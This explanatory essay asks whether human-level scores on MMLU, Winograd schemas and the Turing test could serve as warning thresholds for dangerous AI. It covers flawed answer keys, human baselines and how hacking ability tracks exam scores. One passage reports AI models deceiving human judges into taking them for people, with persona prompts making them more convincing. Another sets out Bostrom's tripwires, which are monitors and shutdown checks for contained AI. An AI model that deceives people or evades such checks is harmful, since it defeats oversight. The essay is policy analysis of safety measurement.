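# Human-level scores on language and knowledge tests as warning thresholds for dangerous AI

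## What a warning threshold is, and what language and knowledge tests measure

The campaign group PauseAI (2025) proposed a treaty that would forbid training any general AI system likely to score above 86% on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, unless someone can guarantee the system's safety. The system's size or the amount of computation used to train it could also trigger the ban.

A warning threshold is a test score that, when an AI system reaches it, counts as a warning of danger or by itself triggers licensing, extra safeguards or a halt to training. Some writers have suggested setting the threshold at human level on tests of language and knowledge. AI systems improve gradually, and nobody knows in advance when one will be able to help build a weapon or break into a power grid. Language and knowledge tests, however, can be used to score every new system, and people can take the same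 tests.

### Language models and how a benchmark scores them

The systems at issue are language models, programs that take in text and assign a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) calls this prediction the fundamental task of language modeling. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris". To write, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

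A language model's predictions depend on internal numbers called parameters, of which a large model has many billions. Training sets them by having the model predict the next word of a passage, comparing the prediction with the actual next word, and adjusting the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. The passages come from enormous collections of text. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) mentions all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites. Developers usually then train the model further with feedback on its answers. Nobody types in the facts of medicine or law. The model picks up any such facts from the text, and its developers have to find out afterward how much it has learned.

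The usual way to find out is to use a benchmark, which is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that stay the same for every model. The score is often the share of correct answers, which includes lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses at the rest, its expected score on a four-option test is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 86% then corresponds to knowing about 81% of the answers, or 72% if the test has two options. The formula is crude because a model with partial knowledge can rule out some options before guessing, but a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what score guessing alone would get.

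The number of questions also matters. On a test of 14,000 questions, chance in which questions are included typically moves a score near 86% by about 0.3 percentage points. On a test of 273 questions, it moves the score by about two points, which makes it harder to tell whether a model scoring near an 86% threshold has really reached it.

### Three kinds of test

A Winograd schema is a test question about what a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The rug did not cover the stain because it was too small," most readers take "it" to mean the rug without noticing that there was anything to decide. Changing "small" to "large" makes "it" refer to the stain, even though the grammar and every other word stay the same.

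*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test made of such pairs, which a computer could grade without an expert judge. Because swapping one word changes the answer, a program that always picks the nearer noun gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. The test presents only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so that program would score 50% on average, the same as guessing. People should score close to 100%. The paper argued that a program has to know something about the world to do better than guessing. In this case, it has to know that a cover must be at least as big as the thing it covers.

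The argument holds only for well-made pairs. Levesque and colleagues warned against pairs like one in which women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or because "they" were carcinogenic. Only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can answer from counts of which words tend to occur together, without reading the sentence. Good pairs were slow to write. Davis produced about three an hour, and the standard collection stopped at 285 sentences, of which researchers often use the first 273. Kocijan and colleagues point out that even checking whether a finished pair follows the rules can be hard. One rule is that word counts must not reveal the answer, but it did not specify whose counts to use or which body of text they should come from.

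MMLU, short for Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, tests knowledge that people have to study to acquire. A question in its style might describe a man who has eaten a strict vegan diet for ten years without supplements and now has anemia and numb feet, and ask which vitamin he most likely lacks: (A) vitamin C, (B) vitamin K, (C) vitamin B12 or (D) vitamin D. The answer is C. For the real test, students gathered 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has at least 100 test questions. Random guessing would score 25% on average.

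In the original MMLU procedure, the tester gives the model up to five solved questions from the same subject, then the new question, then the word "Answer:". The tester compares the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable letter as the model's choice. The model does not have to explain its choice or even write a sentence. An MMLU score obtained this way directly measures next-word prediction on text where predicting well requires knowledge.

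The headline figure is an average, which can hide large differences between subjects. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, it scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, about what guessing would score. It could also complete a statement of the rule for the order of arithmetic operations, but then gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguished between knowing about a procedure and knowing how to apply it. Models have improved enormously since, but the distinction still matters when using a multiple-choice exam to assess danger, because causing serious harm generally requires knowing how to apply procedures.

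In the Turing test, which Alan Turing described in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners, a person and a machine, and has to decide which is the person. The test has no answer key. If the judge asks what each partner had for breakfast, one might say cold pizza and the other toast, and neither reply shows which is the person. The judge keeps asking questions until the time runs out and then has to choose.

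In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this game with 284 psychology undergraduates and paid online workers, and analyzed 1,023 rounds. Judges had five minutes and saw the two conversations side by side. The score is the machine's win rate, the share of rounds in which the judge picks the machine as the human. A rate of 50% means that judges either cannot tell the two apart or are not trying. To rule out the second possibility, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which won only 23% of its rounds.

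In their five-minute conversations, the judges made small talk in 61% of rounds and probed knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by pointing to style, such as a typo that seemed human. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, won about twice as often when instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang as it did with minimal instructions. Since the underlying model was the same, the score reflected its skill at impersonation, and the experimenters' skill at drawing that out, at least as much as its knowledge.

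Levesque and colleagues had complained that a machine must pretend to be a person to pass the Turing test, for example by claiming to have parents and a height. But that pretense matters to someone looking for signs of danger. Jones and Bergen describe the test, narrowly, as a measure of a model's ability to deceive people, and a fraudster could use a model that passes for a person. Winograd schemas and MMLU questions don't come as close to measuring something harmful in itself.

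### Indicators, direct tests and tripwires

A warning indicator is a measurement that suggests danger is nearer without itself showing a dangerous ability. A thermometer on a warehouse wall can serve as a warning indicator for fire. Fires heat rooms, but so do sunny afternoons, so a high reading is a reason to go and look, not proof that something is burning. An MMLU score is the same kind of indicator. A model that answers virology questions well may be closer to helping someone make a pathogen, but nobody has yet seen it help.

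A direct capability evaluation tests whether a model has a particular dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause or enable catastrophic harm if no safeguards were in place. It is like a smoke detector, which responds to something the fire itself gives off. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) suggests having a model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. Each evaluation covers only the capability it tests, so one for biological weapons gives no information about hacking.

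A compute threshold is set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). PauseAI set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach that number, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days. Other drafts set much lower thresholds. Under Article IV of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, countries could carry out training runs below 10²² FLOP without approval.

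One great advantage of measuring computation is that a developer can state the planned amount before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. Outsiders can also check the figure. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would verify limits on FLOP by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. They also concede that new development methods could weaken their scheme. Computation measures what went into a model, and better methods produce a more capable model from the same amount.

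To get people out of the building, the owner needs a rule as well as these instruments. The rule, made beforehand, might be that if the thermometer passes 60 degrees or the detector sounds, everybody leaves and the foreman calls the fire department. In AI policy such a rule is called a tripwire. It fixes a line in advance and states what someone must do when that line is crossed. A tripwire can use any of the instruments, but most readings are not tied to one. When a developer announces that its new model has beaten the human baseline (the score of a stated group of people) on an exam, it has reported an indicator, and no one has to do anything. PauseAI's clause would attach a required action to the same kind of score.

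Any such rule can fail in two ways. It gives a false alarm if the reading crosses the line when no danger is near enough to justify the response, as when people evacuate the warehouse because the sun has heated it. A miss occurs when the danger arrives before the reading crosses the line, or so soon afterward that nobody has time to prepare. The time between the warning and the danger is called the lead time, and a detector that sounds only once the stairs are on fire provides almost none. An instrument can also reach the top of its scale. A thermometer marked only to 50 degrees gives the same reading in a hot room and in a furnace. Similarly, a benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

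Before policy writers took up the word "tripwire", the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it more narrowly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for a safety device inside a single AI project. As the reading-group post *Superintelligence 13* summarizes it, developers run tests that the system does not know about and switch it off if a result falls outside set limits. John Danaher's account of the same chapter for the IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technology, describes three versions. Developers can place detectors around a confined system to catch attempts to communicate with the outside. They can monitor its internal processing for suspicious changes, for instance in how it represents its goals. Or they can test its abilities at regular intervals and shut it down if a new one appears, a skill improves too fast, or the system gets close to a set level.

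Karnofsky uses "tripwire" for the ability itself rather than the device that detects it. His tripwires are capabilities dangerous enough to call for strong and possibly expensive safeguards, such as being able to advise a non-expert on making and releasing a biological weapon. They form the "if" in if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place. A developer that crosses one of Karnofsky's tripwires must delay until the safeguards are ready, whereas Bostrom's tripwire switches the system off. The two senses are closest in Bostrom's ability tests, where a measured level of skill is enough to stop a project.

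Whether a language or knowledge score should serve as a warning threshold depends first on whether it tracks danger or only something that has so far tended to rise alongside it. If it does track danger, somebody still has to set the threshold low enough to leave time for a response but high enough to avoid frequent false alarms. And if more direct tests for danger are feasible, it is reasonable to ask why language and knowledge scores are needed as well.

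## What "human-level" means on a language or knowledge test

A human-level threshold needs a specific score, and MMLU has two human scores that are 55 points apart. Hendrycks and colleagues gave questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the workers got 34.5% right. That is about the score someone would get by knowing one answer in eight and guessing the rest. The figure for experts is 89.8%.

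Hendrycks and colleagues didn't have experts sit the exam, but estimated the figure from the results of the real exams that their questions came from. On the US medical licensing exams, for example, a candidate who does better than 95% of the others gets around 87% right, so they took 87% as the expert level for professional medicine. Where they couldn't find such statistics, they made what they call an educated guess. The resulting average describes someone near the top of the field in law, medicine, virology and 54 other subjects at once. No such person exists, but a committee with one specialist per subject might score about that well.

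The choice between the two figures determines when a model triggers the warning. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in the original tests, so in 2020 it was already above human level if "human" means a paid online worker, but it scored less than half the expert figure. PauseAI's threshold of 86% is close to the expert figure, but if a law specified only "human level on MMLU", developers and regulators could argue for any threshold between 35% and 90%.

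Other tests have human baselines produced by real people, but these have problems too. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores for SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language-understanding tasks on which the best systems had beaten people at six. On most of the tasks, the "human" answer was the majority vote of several workers, which raises the score considerably. If five people each get 80% of the questions right and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. But on a task about word meanings, the human score of 80% was an average of individuals. Reaching the human baseline therefore meant matching a group's majority vote on most tasks but only an average individual on this one.

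The human samples were also small. On six of the tasks, people answered only 100 questions, while the systems answered the full test. On one of these tasks, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89%, with a margin of error of about six points either way. The best system scored 92.4%, a lead too small to show that it was better than people. People also may not have tried their hardest. Workers on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which Declerck and colleagues suggest may explain part of the gap between them and the machines.

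### How a score can change when the model does not

The model's score is also uncertain, mainly for reasons other than chance. For a model scoring 86% on MMLU's 14,079 test questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 14,079), or about 0.6 percentage points either way. Several other factors can move the score by much more, and adding similar questions would not reduce their effect.

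A model's score depends partly on the prompt, the text that the tester gives it. GPT-3's MMLU score fell from 43.9% to about 37.7% without the solved examples that usually come before each question. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, describes a study in which shuffling the answer options on a test like MMLU affected the performance of 11 models. A developer advertising a model will look for the prompt that gets the highest score, but has a reason to stop looking early if a high score would block the model's release.

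Leaked questions can also raise a score. MMLU's questions were already online, so a model's training data may include some of them with their answers. If the model has memorized a fraction *m* of the test and would get a fraction *s* of the remaining questions right, its score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*. A model that would get 80% of unmemorized questions right but has memorized 30% of the test therefore scores 86%, just enough to reach PauseAI's threshold.

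Some developers check for leaks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results. For exams, it scored the model both with and without the questions it had seen in training, and reported the lower score. Outsiders usually can't repeat such checks because they don't have the training data.

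A model can also get answers right for the wrong reasons without having seen the test. Ananya recounts a 2021 experiment in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed Winograd sentences into nonsense that people couldn't be expected to resolve. RoBERTa, a language model that had scored above 80% on the real sentences in some tests, still picked the listed answer at least 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the wording must have hinted at the answers, even though the pairs were carefully written.

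### When the answer key is wrong

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Some questions have a wrong answer marked as correct, or have two correct options. Others make no sense on their own, such as an econometrics question that refers to "equation 16" without showing it. Many of the errors seem to come from copying the questions from their original source.

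An error rate of 6.49% is large compared with the 14% of questions that a model scoring 86% gets wrong. If the model matches the answer key on a quarter of the faulty questions, as it would by guessing, it must be right on about 90% of the sound ones, which puts it slightly above the expert estimate instead of nearly four points below. If it matches the key on half of the faulty questions, the figure is 88.5%, slightly below the expert estimate. Whether the model counts as expert-level therefore depends on how it happens to answer the faulty questions. The experts probably faced fewer of these, since their figure comes largely from official exams, which wouldn't contain errors made in copying the questions for MMLU.

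The errors are also concentrated in certain subjects. Virology, which is relevant to biological weapons, has the highest error rate, at 57% of the questions checked. The ten leading models that Gema and colleagues compared scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. Someone who relied on the published virology scores would have badly underestimated what these models knew.

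Faulty questions can reveal memorization, because a model that knows the subject should disagree with a wrong answer key. But in professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues take this as possible evidence that the models had learned the test's answers during training.

On subjective questions, it may be unclear which answers a test's answer key should count as correct. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on matters such as irony, morality and social situations, and had 117 people rate the possible answers. On average, people agreed with the answer key only 69.7% of the time. When asked whether remarks were supportive, they agreed with it 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. The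 answer key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but people gave it an average rating of 69 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive.

A model that scored 85% on such a test would beat the human baseline by agreeing with the test's makers more often than other people do. Ying and colleagues therefore distinguish "human-level" models, which are at least as accurate as people, from "human-like" models, which resemble people in their mistakes and doubts as well as their accuracy. They chose subjective tasks, and their participants used sliders instead of selecting one option, so the 69.7% figure has little bearing on chemistry or medicine. But "language understanding" includes a good deal of irony and social judgment, so a threshold based on it would have the same problem.

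### Passing for human

Whether a model counts as "human-level" on the Turing test can depend on its instructions, even though the test has no answer key that could contain errors and every round compares the machine with an actual person. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, where a win meant that the judge picked the model over the real person as the human. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its rounds when told to play a slang-using introvert, but 36% with minimal instructions.

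The results also depended on who was judging. The online workers were easier to fool than the undergraduates, who all came from one university. These are the shares of rounds that each machine won:

| Machine and instructions | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal | 26% | 47% |
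| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% |

Meta's Llama, when given the persona, beat the real people when online workers judged and roughly tied with them when undergraduates did. With minimal instructions, Llama and GPT-4.5 both passed with the workers but failed with the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have done better because they shared a campus and its slang with the people they were trying to identify.

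Knowing more does not necessarily help a machine pass this Turing test. Judges who decided that a partner was human because it didn't know something were right more often than most. The persona instructions told the model that it lacked broad knowledge of the world and shouldn't pretend otherwise. Some judges took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They were relying on what they expected of an AI in 2025. Those expectations will change as people get used to newer systems, so a machine that passes now could fail later.

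The result with the persona seems more relevant to a warning threshold. Jones and Bergen argue that it makes little difference whether the model or the prompt's writer deserves the credit, since a developer could train the model to behave that way by default. A fraudster could also write a similar prompt. But the result covers only one persona, chosen after trying five prompts on seven models, in five-minute chats with strangers. It doesn't show how long the deception would last, and Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests to find out.

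### Average and consistent performance

Most scores are averages over questions that the model answers once, so we can learn little from them about whether it would answer the same question correctly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tried to measure this at Google with 544 questions that should be easy for people. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and under the strictest rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly and keeps doing so on repeated tries.

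The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Under the strict rule, they passed an average of only 85.8% of the families, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The models mostly had the ability to do better, since all five solved every family when one success in four tries was enough.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with a 96% to 98% success rate can still fail most jobs with many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never notices them, it has less than a 50% chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake. This calculation is pessimistic because real agents can often check their work and try again.

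The exam makes models look less reliable than they would be on everyday easy questions, because each family started from a question that at least one of five models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries. Misread images also account for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results have limited bearing on tests of language and knowledge. People miscount mugs too, so judging whether a model's consistency is human-level would require having people answer the same variants repeatedly under the same strict rule, including when they were tired and bored.

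Which measure to use for a warning depends on how many failures the person misusing the model can tolerate. Someone trying to guess a way into a computer system may be able to fail a hundred times and succeed once, so the model's best try matters most, and a threshold based on consistent performance would come too late. Someone following a long laboratory procedure with scarce materials needs instructions that are right every time, so a threshold based on the model's best try might come too early.

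### Was GPT-4 human-level at language?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model showed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" but was less capable than people in many real-world situations. Some people concluded that GPT-4 was roughly human-level at language, while others thought the exam results didn't show that.

The case for the claim is strong if "human" means a typical person. GPT-4 scored 169 out of 170 on the verbal part of the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school, which is about the 99th percentile. It reached the 93rd percentile in reading and writing on the SAT, which American high school students take to apply to college. The people who take these exams have usually prepared for them and know English well, while most people in the world don't speak much English. OpenAI also translated MMLU into 26 languages,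 and GPT-4 scored higher in 24 of them than any earlier language model had in English.

Skeptics could point to other rows of the same table. On the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which high school students take for college credit, GPT-4 scored 2 out of 5, between the 8th and 22nd percentile. It also scored 2 in English language and composition, and about average on GRE writing. Skeptics also argued that exams resemble the past papers in a model's training data, and that multiple-choice questions hardly test whether a model grasps what a speaker means beyond the literal words, which is part of using language. If GPT-4 really wrote as well as a trained person at a tiny fraction of the cost, they said, it should have been replacing writers, and there were few reports of that. Defenders replied that many complaints about bad AI writing were about GPT-4's weaker predecessors.

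Even the most famous result depends on which people the model is compared with. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practice. According to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Martinez objected in 2023 that this estimate compared the model with people who took the exam in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing in July, and repeat takers tend to score well below other candidates. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that more conservative comparisons put GPT-4 closer to the 40th to 60th percentile.

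The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ananya quotes, warns against assuming that a model has surpassed people at a general ability because it has surpassed them on a benchmark named after it. GPT-4 outscored the typical test taker on most of the exams it took, but that didn't show it could do whatever a person can do with language. Later models are far more capable, but a regulator enforcing a threshold of "human level at language" in 2023 would have had to choose between a 99th-percentile score on one verbal exam and a score between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on another.

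### What a usable definition has to state

A definition of "human-level" first has to say how many people set the baseline, how they were recruited, what they know, and whether the baseline is their average score, their best member's score or their majority vote. It also has to give their working conditions, such as pay, time limits and access to reference books. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, already covers much of this. Developers who follow it report the number of participants, how they found them, the testing conditions and any differences between the human test and the AI's.

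For the model, the definition has to specify which prompts and tools testers may use, how many tries the model gets, and whether the score that counts is its average, best or worst result. For a warning about misuse, it makes sense to allow the best prompt testers can find, because people who want to misuse a model will look for it too. Experts should remove faulty questions before the test, and testers should keep the rest private. Google published only 112 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam to keep the others private.

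A threshold on MMLU might compare a model with 200 practicing specialists, who are paid their normal hourly rate. Each specialist answers 100 checked, unpublished questions in their own subject, with two minutes per question and no internet access. The model answers the same questions once each, also without internet access, using whichever of ten prompts scored best on a separate set of questions. It crosses the threshold if its average score across subjects at least matches the specialists' average.

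## The argument from language ability to danger, premise by premise

A precisely defined threshold is useless as a warning if crossing it has nothing to do with danger. The case for treating human-level scores on language and knowledge tests as a warning rests on four premises:

1. A system needs general understanding to reach human level on these tests.
2. Catastrophic capabilities also need general understanding, and they arrive after it.
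3. The time between the two is long enough to prepare.
4. People can recognize the signal when it comes.

Under the first two premises, high test scores and dangerous capabilities both require general understanding, but this doesn't show that high scores are a sign of danger. A high score is alarming only if general understanding usually leads to dangerous capabilities fairly soon. And for a low score to be reassuring, any system with general understanding must also do well on the tests, because otherwise one could become dangerous while scoring badly.

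### Etzioni's canaries

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, made the best early case for such warnings in a magazine article in February 2020. He wanted signs like the canaries whose collapse warned miners of bad air. He ruled out the Turing test because a machine that passed it would show that human-level AI had already arrived, and many computer scientists expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to follow quickly. He also ruled out victories at games such as Go, because people had done most of the work of framing the problem for the machine.

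Etzioni proposed watching for AI that sets its own learning problems, drives as well as a person or does the whole job of a doctor. He also thought that limited versions of the Turing test could serve as early warnings. To show how far AI was from passing one, he told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one." Etzioni found it hard to believe that AI unable to tell what "it" referred to was about to take over the world. He would count the warning as triggered if Alexa could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

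Etzioni used the canaries mainly to reassure people. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, summarizes him as arguing that warning signs will appear before artificial general intelligence, leaving ample time to prepare, and that we shouldn't worry about it now. That argument depends on low scores being reassuring. A law that halts training at a certain score needs a different premise, that high scores are a reason for alarm.

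### The fall of the Winograd schemas

Etzioni's trophy question was based on a Winograd schema, and language models had nearly solved the standard collection of these schemas three months before his article. At the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge competition, the best of six programs got 58% of the pronoun questions right. Kocijan and colleagues report that one system reached 72.5% on the 273 standard sentences in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% that November, compared with about 95% for people.

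The 90.1% came from a project at Etzioni's own institute, and the paper, *WinoGrande* (2019), thanks him for his feedback. The researchers paid online workers to write about 44,000 new questions in the style of Winograd schemas, giving each worker a random topic so that the sentences wouldn't all sound alike. Training a language model on these questions made it much better at answering the original schemas.

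The project also produced a harder test. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes how the researchers removed questions whose wording hinted at the answer. They used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trained many simple programs to guess the answers from those numbers. If more than 75% of the programs got a question right, its wording probably gave the answer away, so it became a candidate for removal. After repeated rounds, 12,282 questions were left. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that the best model initially scored 79.1% on this test, compared with 94% for people. GPT-4 still scored 87.5% in 2023. AI was therefore either close to human level on Winograd-style questions in 2019 or still clearly below it in 2023, depending on which set of questions the tester used and whether specially trained models counted.

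Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the people who proposed the challenge, concluded that the models that solved the schemas did not have general understanding. The challenge had rested on the claims that a program which solved it would have a reasonable amount of common sense and could also act intelligently. They wrote that both claims "turned out to be false". They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what "it" means, a machine would have to use it too.

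In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned in an email that the Winograd Schema Challenge would attract clever engineers who would find tricks for this one kind of sentence and learn nothing about understanding. The same year, the researcher Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

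This is strong evidence against relying on a single narrow test, especially one that developers can train a model for, but weaker evidence against the first premise as a whole. A student who does well on one exam may have crammed for it and know little else, but cramming is an implausible explanation if the student does well on forty exams without having studied for any of them. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments they cite used specially trained models and didn't cover newer ones that had learned from ordinary text alone.

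Understanding may also matter less than the premise suggests. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous whether or not it understands what a hospital is. Test scores could serve as a warning without any theory of understanding, as long as dangerous abilities reliably rise with them.

### Do dangerous abilities rise with test scores?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and WinoGrande. The weighted sum of the scores that best captured the differences between models accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores. It would have accounted for much less if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills.

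Ren and colleagues compared this general score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (These figures are negative in the paper because it counts more hazardous knowledge as lower safety.) The general benchmarks had an average correlation of only about 0.68 with one another. So at least among these models, those with higher general scores also tended to have more hazardous knowledge.

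The hazardous-knowledge test is itself an exam, so its correlation with general scores doesn't show that models with high general scores can carry out an attack. Training compute also predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as the general score did, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.91. On this evidence, a language or knowledge threshold has no clear advantage over a compute threshold.

Newer models also tend to be better than older ones at nearly everything, which by itself produces high correlations between scores on different tests. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated for a similar reason, since both increase with age. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and cautions that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Comparing models of about the same age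 reduces this effect.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has published scores for seven models, all released in 2025. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and Cybench is a hacking test. CAISI reports these percentages:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus 4 | 90.2 | 46.9 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 89.8 | 73.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 89.3 | 40.0 |
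| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 89.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.5 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 85.5 | 49.5 |

The exam scores are all within five points of each other, while the hacking scores range from 16.7% to 73.5%. Gpt-oss has the lowest exam score but the second-highest hacking score. The other six models rank in roughly the same order on both tests, so the exam scores do give some indication of hacking ability. But a regulator who saw only the exam scores could not have known that GPT-5 could solve over four times as many hacking tasks as DeepSeek R1.

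### One ability or many?

For a warning threshold, the reason scores rise together matters more than how closely they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so a developer who improves the model's knowledge of history by raising that ability also improves its hacking. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world, a general exam would stop indicating how dangerous a model is as soon as its developer put more or less work than usual into hacking.

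The evidence is mixed. Across the benchmarks that Epoch AI analyzed, one general factor accounted for about half of the variation. Models scored high on a second, weaker factor if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on this factor, which fits the company's focus on coding. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Other studies have found one factor or three, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mostly to changes in the models tested and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

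Kimi, a series of models from the Chinese company Moonshot whose parameters anyone can download, provides a more direct test. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored close to the best American models on general measures but was much weaker at hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 scored 60 on a composite of nine evaluations, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure hacking, government testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and asked them to turn each flaw into a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

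Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. To limit misuse, it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

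The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The two versions, presumably about equally good at exams, therefore differed noticeably in a dangerous ability, which shouldn't happen if a single underlying ability determines everything. But the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, probably because Moonshot had kept the ordinary programming material, and finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it. That overlap would make it hard to build a model that is excellent at programming but very bad at hacking.

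So the second premise roughly holds for abilities that share a lot with ordinary useful work. Relying on it is riskier for abilities that depend on special data or practice, because a developer can add or remove these without much effect on scores on a general exam.

### Long tasks and systems without language

Exams consist of short questions, but breaking into a company's network may take hours of planning, trying things and recovering from mistakes. Critics of language thresholds argue that exams don't measure this kind of extended work at all. At the end of 2025, when several models were scoring around 90% on MMLU-Pro, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the hacking test CyScenarioBench, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

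Exam scores do carry some information about long tasks, however. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model with capability *C* scores σ(α(*C* − *D*)) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and α reflects how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The predicted score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. As capability rises further, the score climbs quickly at first and then flattens near 100%.

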